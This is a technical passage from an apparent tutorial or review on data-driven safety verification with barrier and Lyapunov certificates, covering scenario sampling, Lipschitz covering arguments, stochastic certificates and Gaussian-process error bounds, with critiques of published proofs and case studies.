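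In *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) introduced the function now called G, which extends the result to samples from very general spaces, including whole signals. They designed a filter to detect cyber intrusions in a power network and sampled four-second disturbance signals whose shape depended on a single random number. With 22,618 signals, they could say with 99% confidence that the filter's worst-case response was within 0.0005 of the value computed from the samples.

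Their paper also explains why the program needs a margin. Suppose we want the largest x that is no greater than d for every d between 0 and 1. The answer is x = 0. If we only check sampled values of d, the answer is the smallest sample, which is positive with probability one. The sampled solution therefore violates the full problem's constraints however many samples we draw, although the violation gets smaller as we draw more.

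The main theorem in that paper compares optimal values. For barrier certificates, it implies that the best K for the full problem is at most K* + L G⁻¹(ε). If this bound is not positive, a valid certificate exists, which is enough to prove that the system is safe. The theorem does not establish that the function returned by the solver is valid, which an engineer needs in order to monitor B during operation. The three-step proof above does establish this.

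Nejati and colleagues used this relation to verify noise-free systems with unknown dynamics in both discrete and continuous time. They tested it on room temperature, a jet-engine compressor and the DC motor mentioned earlier, with its quarter of a million samples. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* applies the inequality to noisy systems, which requires a further confidence term for the noise.

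That second paper's bounds are looser than necessary for two reasons. First, its constraint for the initial set applies only inside that set, so the combined constraint can jump at the edge. The paper therefore treats the initial set, the unsafe set and X as three regions and lowers the confidence to 1 − 3β. The proof above applies the scenario theorem once to all constraints together, which gives confidence 1 − β, provided that G counts only the part of each ball inside the relevant region. Second, the paper adds up the Lipschitz constants of the separate conditions, unless the functions are analytic. The largest constant always suffices, because the maximum of several functions cannot change faster than the fastest of them. If four conditions have equal constants, adding them makes L four times as large as necessary, which requires sixteen times as many samples in two dimensions.

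### Where the constant comes from

Physical knowledge is the most reliable source of L. Suppose the laws of motion imply that the state's velocity has a Lipschitz constant of 2 per second. The distance between two solutions then grows by at most a factor of e^(2 × 0.1) in a 0.1-second time step, so L_f = e^(2 × 0.1) ≈ 1.22 is a true upper bound. Such bounds can be very loose. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues found the standard bound too conservative for their power network and searched for a Lyapunov-like function to get a tighter one. The search needed the network's equations, and the resulting constant of 0.02 applies only within a stated range of frequencies, angles and powers.

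The Lipschitz constant of B poses a different problem, because the engineer doesn't know B until the program is solved. For a quadratic barrier xᵀPx, the bound on L is proportional to the size of the matrix P, but the engineer needs L beforehand to decide how many samples to collect. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* caps the size of P, computes L for the cap, and adds the cap to the program as a constraint. If the program finds no certificate, the engineer raises the cap and tries again.

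Raising the cap does not help in the noise-free program, where all the constraints scale together. Doubling the cap doubles both the margin and L, so the required r stays the same. In the paper's program for noisy systems, B has to stay below 1 on the initial set. This fixes the scale, so a higher cap can allow a steeper barrier with a larger value on the unsafe set. An engineer who plans several attempts on the same data also has to divide β among them, as with several templates.

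When no physical bound on f is available, the engineer can estimate L from data. The simplest estimate is the steepest slope of g between any two sampled states, which may be below the true L but never above it. The engineer can try to correct for this using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. This involves recording the steepest slope in each of many batches of samples and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. The distribution has a finite upper endpoint, which is used as the estimate of L.

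### When the estimate is too small

Neither ε nor β accounts for an error in L. For example, in the halving system from the previous section, each step halves the state's distance to 0.4, except that any state within 0.0005 of 0.4 jumps to 0.95, which is unsafe. To prove safety, the engineer wants to show that no state up to 0.7 moves above 0.7 in one step.

Suppose the engineer checks the 70 states 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.695. Every state up to 0.7 is within r = 0.005 of one of them. None of the 70 is in the exceptional interval, and the highest successor is 0.5475, which leaves a margin of 0.1525. The slope between any two observed successors is 0.5, so every method of estimating L from these data, including extreme value theory, gives 0.5. The margin needed for the covering argument is then only Lr = 0.0025. The check passes with about 60 times that margin, but every run still becomes unsafe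 at step 11.

The system has no finite Lipschitz constant because of the jump. If we replace the jump with a steep ramp, in which the successor climbs from 0.4 to 0.95 over a distance of 0.0001, the constant is about 5,500. An engineer who knew this would have to check states about 0.000055 apart, and about eighteen of them would fall into the exceptional interval and reveal the problem. The covering argument cannot accept this barrier if it uses the correct L, but an estimate of L from 70 states leaves the problem undetected.

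Machines that make contact with objects often have discontinuous dynamics. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies simulated systems of this kind, including a cart that stops dead when it hits a wall. The cart keeps its speed just short of the wall and loses all of it at the wall, so the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant there. In the experiments, a language model writes a program that predicts the cart's motion, and the program is accepted if it reproduces sampled runs. With the wall at its most remote position, a random run hits it with probability 0.0024, and a hundred runs all miss it about 79% of the time. A planner that relies on a program without the wall then drives the cart into the wall in every episode.

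The same paper proves a minimum size for the region an error occupies when a finite constant does exist. If two models have Lipschitz constants of at most L and differ by η at one state, they differ by more than a smaller amount t at every state in the domain within a distance of (η − t)/(2L). With t = 0.01, an error of 0.55 can fit into an interval of width 0.001 only if L is at least 540. Aguilar Martín applies a similar argument to the cart's test runs and finds that they would have exposed an error as large as the wall's for any pair of models with L up to 5.77. This holds only in the part of the state space that the test runs cover well, where the misled planner makes 1.9% of its queries.

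A contact that acts gradually, such as a spring bumper, has a finite Lipschitz constant, though it may be large. For a true jump, the engineer can split X along the jump and cover each side separately, using a different constant for each. This requires knowing where the jump is, and in the halving system the engineer does not know its location.

### Training a network with the margin built in

The covering argument applies to a neural certificate if training enforces the margin at the samples, which means setting η in the earlier loss to at least L r. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea with samples from an expert's safe runs, and requires a margin matched to the density of those samples. Anand and Zamani's *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems* (2023) includes the condition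 on margin and Lipschitz constants in the training of both certificate and controller, so successful training removes the need for a separate verifier.

The same circular problem arises here because L_B changes with the weights. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, a simple upper bound on L_B is the product of the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Three layers with factors 2, 3 and 1 give L_B ≤ 6. Scaling up the weights to increase the margin doesn't help, because L_B grows too, so the engineer has to limit L_B during training or include it in the loss.

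Once training ends, the engineer can use a grid check or Kanamori and Takeda's test on fresh samples, however many weights the network has.

### Spending fewer samples deep inside the safe set

A uniform grid spaces samples equally, although much larger errors are acceptable in the middle of the safe set than at its boundary. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, exploit this difference to use fewer samples. They aim to prove that the system never leaves a set on which their function h is at most zero.

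The check at every sampled state y is that h(f(y)) ≤ (1 − a)h(y) − δ. The goal is to show from this that h(f(x)) ≤ (1 − a′)h(x) at every state x in the set, with a′ larger than a. Since h is negative inside the set, the second condition is weaker, and the difference between the two gives extra margin. With a = 0.2, a′ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, a sampled state at level −1 must move to −0.81 or lower, while the final condition requires only −0.6 or lower, which leaves a margin of 0.21. At level −0.0086, close to the boundary, the margin is only about 0.012.

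They divide the set into segments between successive levels of h and choose a sampling distance for each. If γ is the highest level in a segment, the permitted distance to the nearest sample is

(δ + (a′ − a)|γ|) / (L_h (L_f + 1 − a′)),

where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. The constants are the same in every segment, and only the distance changes. With the paper's values of L_h = 1.685 and L_f = 1.43, it is 0.061 at level −1 and 0.0034 at level −0.0086. In two dimensions, the area near the boundary therefore needs about 320 times as many samples per unit as the deepest part.

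The test system is a two-dimensional oscillator with a limited control input. It has to stay between 0.4 and 2.8 from the origin. Mulagaleti and Del Prete trained h and the controller together on 20,000 states, using small networks with ten units per layer, and then certified h with and without segments:

| a′ | Samples with one distance throughout | Segments | Samples with segments | Time with segments |
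|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

Using segments reduces the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 19, but the time grows with the number of segments because the algorithm draws points from a larger, simpler region and discards those outside the segment. If a sample fails the check, the engineer can add it to the training data and retrain.

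The certified set in these tests is slightly smaller than the set where h ≤ 0. For a′ = 0.4, it is the set where h ≤ −0.0086, so the engineer also has to confirm that it contains the initial states.

The experiment's value of L_f is a more serious weakness. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use the largest ratio observed over many pairs of states. They correctly describe this as a lower bound, but their proof needs an upper bound, so the result is strong evidence that the set is safe, but not a proof. They mention the alternative of combining the controller's constant with that of the open-loop dynamics, which would give a true upper bound.

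Their random version, which gives a confidence level instead of certainty, also has a gap at the edges of the segments. It assumes that if the largest ball inside the violating set has radius r, every violating state is within about r of a good one. But if the violating set on the interval [0, 1] is all states below 0.1, the largest ball inside it has radius 0.05, while the state 0 is 0.1 away from the nearest good state. The function G avoids this error because it counts only the part of a ball inside the region. The same correction would repair the proof but require more samples. A grid has a similar problem if the algorithm discards points just outside a segment, since a state near the edge may then have no grid point close to it.

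## Certificates for systems with random noise

The covering arguments so far relied on each state having a single successor. When random noise acts on the system, the same state can lead to many successors, and a recorded transition shows only one of them. The successor condition must then use an average over the noise, which the engineer has to estimate from repeated experiments. A certificate that satisfies this condition proves a lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

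### The conditions and the bound they give

The system is now x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)), where the disturbances w(0), w(1), … are independent draws from one distribution. A stochastic barrier certificate is a function B that is never negative on X and satisfies, for some λ > 1 and c ≥ 0:

- B(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state;
- B(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state;
- the expected value of B(f(x, w)) is at most B(x) + c at every state in X.

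From any initial state, a run then avoids the unsafe set for H steps with probability at least

1 − (1 + cH)/λ.

To see why, suppose that a run freezes when it enters the unsafe set. Each step raises the expected value of B by at most c, and B stays constant once a run freezes, so after H steps the expected value is at most 1 + cH. Let p be the probability that the run has frozen by then. Frozen runs have B ≥ λ and all others have B ≥ 0, so the expected value is at least pλ. Therefore p is at most (1 + cH)/λ.

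The argument holds only if the run stays in X, because the conditions do not constrain B outside X. Normally distributed noise can push the state out of any bounded region, so the engineer must either count leaving X as unsafe or bound the probability of leaving separately.

For example, let x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + w(k), where w is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The system starts in [−1, 1], and states with |x| ≥ 3 are unsafe. If B(x) = x², then B is at most 1 on the initial set and at least λ = 9 on the unsafe set. The expected value of B after one step is 0.64x² + 0.01, so c = 0.01 is enough. The probability of staying safe for 50 steps is therefore at least 1 − (1 + 50 × 0.01)/9, or about 0.833.

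The true probability of a safe run is practically 1, since the successor of x = 1 is normally between 0.5 and 1.1. Most of the gap between this probability and the bound comes from the certificate, not the noise, because even with c = 0 the bound would be only 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.889. The steeper function B(x) = x⁴ has λ = 81 and c ≈ 0.00093, which gives a bound of 0.987 over the same 50 steps.

A stricter successor condition also improves the bound. If the expected value of B after one step is at most κB(x) + c for some κ below 1, and λ is at least c/(1 − κ), the safety probability is at least

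(1 − 1/λ)(1 − c/λ)^H.

For B(x) = x² and κ = 0.64, this gives 0.841 instead of 0.833. The preprint of *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* prints this formula without the exponent H, which would make the bound independent of the horizon. Since κ multiplies the unknown coefficients of B, the program is no longer convex. The paper therefore tries a finite list of values for κ, which have to share β among them. (Its theorem multiplies β by the number of values, although its own proof requires dividing.)

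### Two layers of sampling

The same paper turns these conditions into a scenario program when both f and the noise distribution are unknown. The engineer draws N states from X and runs N̂ separate one-step experiments from each. In the successor condition, the average of B over the N̂ observed successors replaces the expected value, and an allowance δ covers the averaging error. The constraint at a sampled state x is then

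average of B(successors) + δ ≤ B(x) + c + K,

where K is the slack variable from the noise-free program. The constraint is still linear in the coefficients of B, λ, c and K. If K is negative enough to cover the distance between samples, by the Lipschitz argument of the previous section, the paper concludes that

P( safety probability ≥ 1 − ρ ) ≥ 1 − 3β − β_s.

The outer probability refers to the data, and the safety probability inside the brackets refers to the noise in a future run. Each term belongs to a different random draw:

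| Term | What is random | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | The noise during a future run | A better certificate |
| β | The N sampled states | More states |
| β_s | The N̂ noise draws at each state | More draws per state |

The factor 3 and the absence of ε carry over from the noise-free case. More data can lower ρ a little by allowing a smaller δ, but ρ cannot fall below the system's true probability of becoming unsafe.

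The safety probability here applies to every initial state, unlike a bound from random trajectories. If ρ = 0.2 and the bound is correct, a run from any given initial state is safe with probability at least 80%.

### How many noise draws the average needs

The rule for N̂ comes from Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity with variance v differs from its mean by δ or more with probability at most v/δ². If B(f(x, w)) has variance at most M, the average of N̂ draws has variance at most M/N̂. It is therefore within δ of the expected value with probability at least 1 − β_s if

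N̂ ≥ M/(δ²β_s).

For M = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and β_s = 0.01, this gives 400 draws.

This calculation covers one state and a function B chosen before the draws. The theorem requires the averages to be accurate at all N states at once, for a function that the program has fitted to those same draws, and the proof does not justify either extension.

The number of states matters because the engineer takes new draws at each one. If each of 100,000 averages could fail with probability 0.01, about a thousand might fail in a typical data set. A union bound solves this by allowing each state a failure probability of only 0.01/100,000. Chebyshev's inequality then requires 40 million draws per state instead of 400.

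Other inequalities require far fewer draws if B(f(x, w)) stays within a range of length 1. Hoeffding's inequality, whose bound on the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of draws, requires ln(N/β_s)/(2δ²), or 3,224 draws per state. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance bound and requires only 344. For a fixed function with these values, the original 400 draws are therefore enough for all 100,000 states, although the published proof does not establish this.

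Fitting B to the draws is a separate problem, because the program may select coefficients for which the averages happen to be too low. For this reason, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) object in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* that the Chebyshev step "requires additional justification", both in this method and in two later versions of it. Wu and colleagues also raise the objection in their 2025 paper on one-step certification.

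The 2026 paper offers part of a repair. It uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random noise, to bound the averaging error for every function in a template at once. Suppose the vector of coefficients has length at most A and the vector of basis functions has length at most 1. At a fixed state, the average is then within δ of the expected value from below, with confidence 1 − β_s, for every choice of coefficients if

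N̂ ≥ (A²/δ²)(2 + √(2 ln(1/β_s)))².

The paper states this for known dynamics, but the inequality concerns only the successors of one state. Combining it with a union bound over 100,000 states closes both gaps. This requires about 23,600 draws per state for A = 1 and the earlier δ and β_s.

A more elementary repair uses the fact that B is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. The error in the average of B is the same weighted sum of the errors in the averages of the basis functions, and those errors do not depend on the fitted coefficients. Suppose there are ten basis functions, each with a range of length 1, and the coefficients' absolute values sum to at most 1. If the average of each basis function is accurate to within δ, then so is the average of every B in the template. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all ten functions at all 100,000 states requires 3,823 draws per state.

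| What the draws must cover | Method | Draws per state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed B, one state | Chebyshev | 400 |
| Fixed B, 100,000 states | Chebyshev | 40,000,000 |
| Fixed B, 100,000 states | Hoeffding | 3,224 |
| Fixed B, 100,000 states | Bernstein | 344 |
| Fitted B, 100,000 states | Rademacher complexity | about 23,600 |
| Fitted B, 100,000 states | Hoeffding on ten basis functions | 3,823 |

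The repairs need more draws as the coefficients grow. If the coefficients' absolute values add up to 10 instead of 1, each basis average has to be ten times as accurate, which takes a hundred times as many draws. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities also require a bounded range. Normally distributed noise does not provide one, so the engineer needs an assumption about its tails.

The published certificates may still be correct despite the gap in the proof. With 400 draws and M = 0.01, the average has a standard deviation of 0.005, so δ is ten standard deviations. If the average is close to normally distributed, an error of that size practically never happens, even among millions of states. But the proof does not establish the stated confidence. Kong and colleagues avoid the problem in their continuous-time method by calculating the expected rate of change from the system's equations.

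### What the case studies establish

*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* includes three simulated case studies, each with a claimed safety probability of at least 0.80:

| System | Steps | States | Noise draws per state | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures in three rooms | 3 | 6,000,000 | 400 | 99% |
| Car keeping its lane | 3 | 6,000,000 | 3,000 | 90% |
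| Room with a heater, controller designed from data | 60 | 1,500,000 | 833,330 | 95% |

The three-room study needs 2.4 billion transitions, and the heater study needs about 1.25 trillion. The paper reports computing times of two to five minutes, which can hardly include simulating that many transitions one by one. Collecting that many from a physical system would be infeasible.

The certificate for the three rooms has c = 0.627 and λ = 14.872, so the bound over three steps is 1 − 2.881/14.872, or about 0.806. When the model is known, the same kind of certificate gives a bound of 0.875. The paper attributes the difference to the conservatism needed when working from samples.

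All three systems stay safe with a probability well above 0.80. The car travels at 5 metres per second and starts at most half a metre from the centre line, while the unsafe region begins 6 metres from it. The car covers only 1.5 metres in three steps of 0.1 seconds, so it would take a very large disturbance to reach the unsafe region. Even if the heater ran at full power indefinitely, the room would settle at about 24.3 °C, well below the upper limit of 27 °C. These studies show that the program can produce certificates, but they do not test it on a system with an appreciable risk.

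The paper also reports 10,000 simulated runs of the heater, all of which stay safe. By the binomial test, these runs alone show with 95% confidence that the probability of a run becoming unsafe is at most 0.03%, while the certificate's bound is 20%. The 0.03% bound holds only for the starting temperatures used in the simulation, but the certificate covers every starting temperature between 22 °C and 23 °C.

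The paper also tried to prove a safety probability of 0.90 for the heater. The optimal K was 0.09 with 10,000 states and 2.09 with 3 million. The paper concludes that a higher safety probability requires more samples. However, each new state only adds constraints, so it cannot lower K. Once K is positive, more states will not help, and the engineer needs a richer template or a smaller δ.

The stated goal of the three-room study is to keep every room between 17 °C and 29 °C, but the unsafe set contains only temperatures above 29 °C, so the certificate addresses only overheating. The model has no heating and an outside temperature of 10 °C. If all three rooms start at 17 °C, they cool to about 16.6 °C in the first step, so the run leaves X, which the theorem does not allow.

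The three studies also use Lipschitz constants estimated from data, which the stated confidence does not cover. For the rooms, the estimate of 1.5 gives a test value of −0.066, just below the limit of zero. But the printed certificate changes by about 4.7 per degree when all rooms are at 30 °C. The theorem uses the largest Lipschitz constant among the conditions, so the constant must be at least 4.7, which raises the test value to about +0.77. The large constant belongs to the conditions on states alone, which the engineer can check directly from the formula for B. For the successor condition, the model's equations give a constant below 1, so 1.5 is large enough there, but someone with only the data could not know that.

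### Choosing the sample size afterwards

A wait-and-judge method first solves the scenario program, then calculates ε from the number of support constraints, which are the samples whose removal would change the solution. Fewer support constraints give a smaller ε, much as a smaller compression set does for a neural certificate.

Salamati and colleagues applied this method in 2022 to the water levels in two connected tanks. The levels start around 2 metres and are unsafe when both are between 9 and 10 metres. From 70,000 states with 400 noise draws each, they concluded with 99% confidence that the probability of staying safe over five steps is at least 0.90. The earlier method needed 1,337,297 states and about two hours of computing to reach the same conclusion, while this one took under 30 seconds.

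This result does not follow from the paper's formula. The paper assumes ten support constraints, the upper limit for nine decision variables, and gives ε = 0.000067. At such confidence levels, the formula always gives an ε above 10/70,000, which is more than twice the paper's value. Solving the equation correctly gives ε ≈ 0.00036, which raises the test value from −0.017 to about +0.10. The test fails because this value must be at most zero.

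If ε is corrected and K stays at its reported value, the wait-and-judge test needs about 268,000 states. The earlier method would need about 189,000 to use the same margin. It used 1.3 million in the reported comparison because its error tolerance was fixed in advance at 0.04, although the program left a margin of about 0.10. The reported saving therefore comes from the choice of tolerance and the error in ε, not from counting support constraints. With nine variables and this confidence level, wait-and-judge gives a smaller ε only if there are at most five support constraints.

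Both figures are also too low because the paper's margin formula leaves out the size of the state set. For a square with 9-metre sides, including the size multiplies the required number of states by about 100, to 28 million and 19 million.

*Safety verification of stochastic systems* (2022) instead uses repetitive scenario design, in which the engineer solves a smaller program, tests the solution on fresh samples, and starts again if it fails. Wu and her colleagues' objection to the Chebyshev step applies to this method as well as to wait-and-judge.

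### Sampling only the noise

An engineer who knows f but not the noise distribution doesn't need to sample states. Wu and colleagues assume that the engineer can record disturbances directly and use the same recorded values at every state. They impose the conditions at every state using sums of squares, the algebraic technique from the early work on barrier certificates.

The first method looks for a polynomial h that is at most zero outside the safe set. The certified set consists of the safe states where h is positive. For each recorded disturbance d, the method requires h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x) at every safe state x, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A state that starts in the certified set therefore stays there under every recorded disturbance.

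Each disturbance counts as one sample, so the convex scenario bound applies. Under this bound, the probability that a new disturbance violates the inequality at even one state is at most ε. A run of k steps involves k independent disturbances, so it stays in the certified set with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The same confidence level applies to all states and all k steps, and the method does not need an average or a Lipschitz constant.

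The paper tests the method on a two-dimensional system that must stay in a disc. When the certificate must hold for every possible disturbance, a polynomial of degree 4 or 6 certifies nothing, and one of degree 8 certifies 45% of the disc. With recorded disturbances and ε = 0.01, a polynomial of degree 4 certifies 65% of the disc. With 99.9% confidence, a run that starts there stays safe for five steps with probability at least 0.951. The polynomial has 15 coefficients, so the scenario formula requires 4,382 disturbances, and the computation takes about eight minutes. With ε = 0.5, the certified share rises to 86%, but the guaranteed five-step safety probability falls to 0.03.

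On a jet-engine model with large disturbances, this method certifies no state for any ε up to 0.99, because its certificate must hold for every recorded disturbance, however rare. The paper's second method uses the expected value instead. It scales the barrier to be at least 1 outside the safe set and bounds the probability of leaving that set in one step by B(x) + c. For the jet engine, c is 0.0479, compared with 0.0379 when the distribution is known, and the difference is the 0.01 allowance for averaging errors. By the paper's formula, this allowance requires at least 290 million disturbances, which is feasible only because drawing one in a simulation takes almost no computation.

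This second guarantee holds separately for each state. For any state chosen in advance, at most 0.1% of data sets give a false bound, but which data sets fail can vary by state. Every data set might therefore give a false bound at some state, and a run of many steps could reach such a state, so the paper claims only one-step safety for the second method.

Affine dynamics can remove this restriction. If x becomes Ax + d and the barrier is B(x) = a·x + b, the noise affects the expected value of B at the next step only through a·E[d], so the averaging error is the same at every state. For example, if the noise is scalar and lies between −0.1 and 0.1, 4,239 recorded disturbances are enough to estimate its mean to within 0.005 with 99% confidence. This estimate works for all states and all coefficients. The one-step bounds then combine into a bound for many steps.

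A single affine function cannot be low in the middle of the safe set and high on all sides of it, so a useful barrier needs several pieces, one for each region of X. *Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design* (2023) developed such piecewise certificates. When Wu and her co-authors apply their averaging argument to them, they evaluate the successor with the formula for the region that the state has just left. If the noise carries the state into another region, where B has a different formula, the condition may understate the rise in B. The argument is valid if the old formula is never lower than B in the new region, but their paper does not state this requirement. It also gives no numerical comparison with the earlier method, because the code for that method is not public.

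The same idea would cover the polynomial systems in the paper's examples, where the expected value of B depends on the noise only through finitely many moments, such as the means of d and d². Accurate estimates of these moments would limit the averaging error at all states at once. The paper instead proposes extending its results with a grid and Lipschitz constants, and leaves this to future work.

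### One step of a system with unknown dynamics

If f is unknown too and no Lipschitz constant is available, the engineer has to settle for less. The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues aims for a statement with three levels: with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of remaining safe for one more step. (Here δ is a failure probability, not the averaging allowance.)

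In the simplest version, the engineer observes one transition from each of N random states. The scenario bound then limits the probability that a random state and a random disturbance together violate the certificate condition to at most ε. The engineer can choose any α₁ and α₂ whose product is ε. By Markov's inequality, the share of states where the violation probability exceeds α₂ is then at most α₁.

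For a template with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.001, the convex scenario bound requires 43,816 transitions. From these data, the engineer can conclude both that at least 90% of safe states have a 99% chance of remaining safe and that at least 99% of them have a 90% chance.

The method needs only one noise draw per state, whereas Salamati and his co-authors need at least 400 in all their studies. If the simulator can return to the same state, the engineer can also take several draws there to distinguish a rare disturbance from a state that is often unsafe. Wu and colleagues use this design for a version where the safety probability varies from state to state.

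Neither version gives a safety probability for a whole run, because the dynamics can take every run into the excluded states, as in the halving system.

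## Learning the dynamics first with Gaussian processes and kernel error bounds

The methods so far fit the certificate directly to observed transitions. An engineer can instead fit a model of f to the transitions, bound the model's error at every state, and search for a certificate that works for every system within that bound. Samari and colleagues call this the indirect approach and point out that the error is hard to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems. Gaussian processes are a popular model because they come with a formula for the error.

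### A prediction and its uncertainty

Suppose the state is a single number. A kernel k(x, y) describes how closely we expect f(x) and f(y) to be related. The common squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²)), equals 1 when x = y, 0.61 when x and y are ℓ apart, and nearly zero when they are 4ℓ apart.

The engineer has N sampled states and a vector y of measured successors, with an assumed noise variance λ. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the sampled states, and k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and those states. Gaussian-process regression predicts f(x) with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x):

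μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured successors. The standard deviation σ is small near the samples and grows with distance from them. For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the engineer sampled but not on the measured values, so a surprising measurement doesn't increase it.

If f were a random draw from the process, it would lie within 2σ(x) of μ(x) with a probability of about 95% at any one state. A certificate needs a statement about one fixed f and all states at once. With confidence 1 − β,

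|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ κσ(x) at every x.

Many papers write β for the multiplier κ, but κ is not a probability. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version that a computer can evaluate:

κ = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/β)).

Here R limits the measurement noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and ‖f‖ is the norm of f, a measure of its complexity. (The paper's main formula counts the logarithm of the determinant twice, which is valid but gives a larger κ than necessary.)

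For example, suppose the engineer takes 100 readings at a single state, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and k(x, x) = 1. Then σ is about 0.01, and the noise term in κ is 4.3 at 99% confidence. If ‖f‖ = 10, κ is 14.3 and the error bound at that state is 0.143, compared with 0.02 under the two-sigma rule.

### What the norm measures

The norm depends on the kernel. Under the squared-exponential kernel, it penalises rapid oscillation heavily, but its value has no simple physical meaning. The norm is easier to interpret for the kernel on X = [−1, 1] with k(x, y) = min(|x|, |y|) if x and y have the same sign, and k(x, y) = 0 otherwise. Every function f with a finite norm then satisfies f(0) = 0, and ‖f‖² is the integral of the squared slope of f over X.

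If the measurements are exact, μ joins them by straight lines, and between neighbouring samples a and b,

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

We can prove directly that the error bound now holds with κ = ‖f‖. The error f − μ is zero at both a and b. If it equals e at x, its squared slope must integrate to at least e²/(x − a) over [a, x] and e²/(b − x) over [x, b]. These add up to e²/σ²(x). The integral of the squared slope over all of X cannot exceed ‖f‖², so |e| is at most ‖f‖σ(x).

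### The tightened condition

Suppose V has Lipschitz constant L. Then

V(f(x)) ≤ V(μ(x)) + L|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ V(μ(x)) + Lκσ(x),

so V decreases at x for every system within the error bound if

V(μ(x)) + Lκσ(x) < V(x).

The same step turns the barrier condition, which allows B to rise by at most c, into B(μ(x)) + Lκσ(x) ≤ B(x) + c. If the state has several coordinates, the engineer fits one Gaussian process to each coordinate and combines the errors.

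For the earlier system f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³ on [−1, 1] with the slope kernel, the squared slope integrates to 1.044, so ‖f‖ is about 1.02. The engineer doesn't know f but knows that its norm is at most 1.1. She records 40 exact transitions from states 0.05 apart and uses f(0) = 0 as one more data point. σ reaches its maximum of 0.112 halfway between neighboring data points, where the error bound is 0.123.

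Let V(x) = |x|, which has L = 1. At x = 0.275 the mean is 0.142, and the condition holds because 0.142 + 0.123 = 0.265 is less than 0.275. At x = 0.225 it fails because 0.115 + 0.123 = 0.238 is more than 0.225. The condition holds whenever |x| is between 0.25 and 1, and every state closer to the origin moves to within 0.24 of the origin. All runs from X therefore enter [−0.25, 0.25] and stay there.

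With V(x) = x², L is 2, and the same data prove a decrease only when |x| is at least 0.6. This loss comes from using the steepest slope of V everywhere. The engineer can avoid it here by evaluating V at both ends of the interval μ(x) ± κσ(x).

The tightened condition must still hold at every state in X, which the engineer can check with a grid and a Lipschitz constant or with a solver. Because μ and σ are explicit formulas, each check requires only computation, whereas the earlier Lipschitz method of covering X needed a recorded transition at every grid point.

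### Learning without losing stability

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use the tightened condition to decide which experiments are safe. They start with a rough model, a Lyapunov function and a controller that stabilises a small region. Their method then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the largest level set of V in which the tightened condition holds. The system returns to equilibrium from every state in this set.
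2. Among the states and inputs whose successors are sure to stay in the set, it chooses the pair with the most uncertain prediction and measures the transition.
3. It updates the model and improves the controller.

The earlier *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) collected data within such a region without changing the controller.

The 2017 experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The initial model's mass was too low, and it left out friction. After 50 measurements, the method found a much better neural-network controller and a larger certified region, which lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning.

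The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the experiment, though. Berkenkamp and colleagues set κ to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative, and they acknowledge that this choice covers each state separately. The stability proof needs the condition to hold at all states in the region simultaneously.

### A barrier certificate from 35 measurements

In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) apply the approach to safety in continuous time. The system is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where g is known and f is not. At every state, some input must keep B from rising for all errors within the bound. With 35 noisy measurements of f for a two-dimensional jet-engine model, they report a controller that keeps the system safe forever, from every initial state, with probability at least 0.9839.

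This figure doesn't come from their formula for κ, which contains quantities they consider too hard to compute. They fix the error bound at 0.05 instead. The largest σ is 0.036, so κ is about 1.4. The formula includes the information gain, which measures how much the samples can reveal about f. With their kernel and noise level, a single measurement adds more than 6 to the information gain, so κ would exceed 1,000 even if the norm were zero, and the error bound would be above 35.

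They obtain the probability from a million random simulations instead, but don't describe what each one draws. If the simulations compare the model with the true f, an engineer who doesn't know f cannot repeat them. If they draw possible functions from the Gaussian process, the result depends on the assumption that the process describes f correctly.

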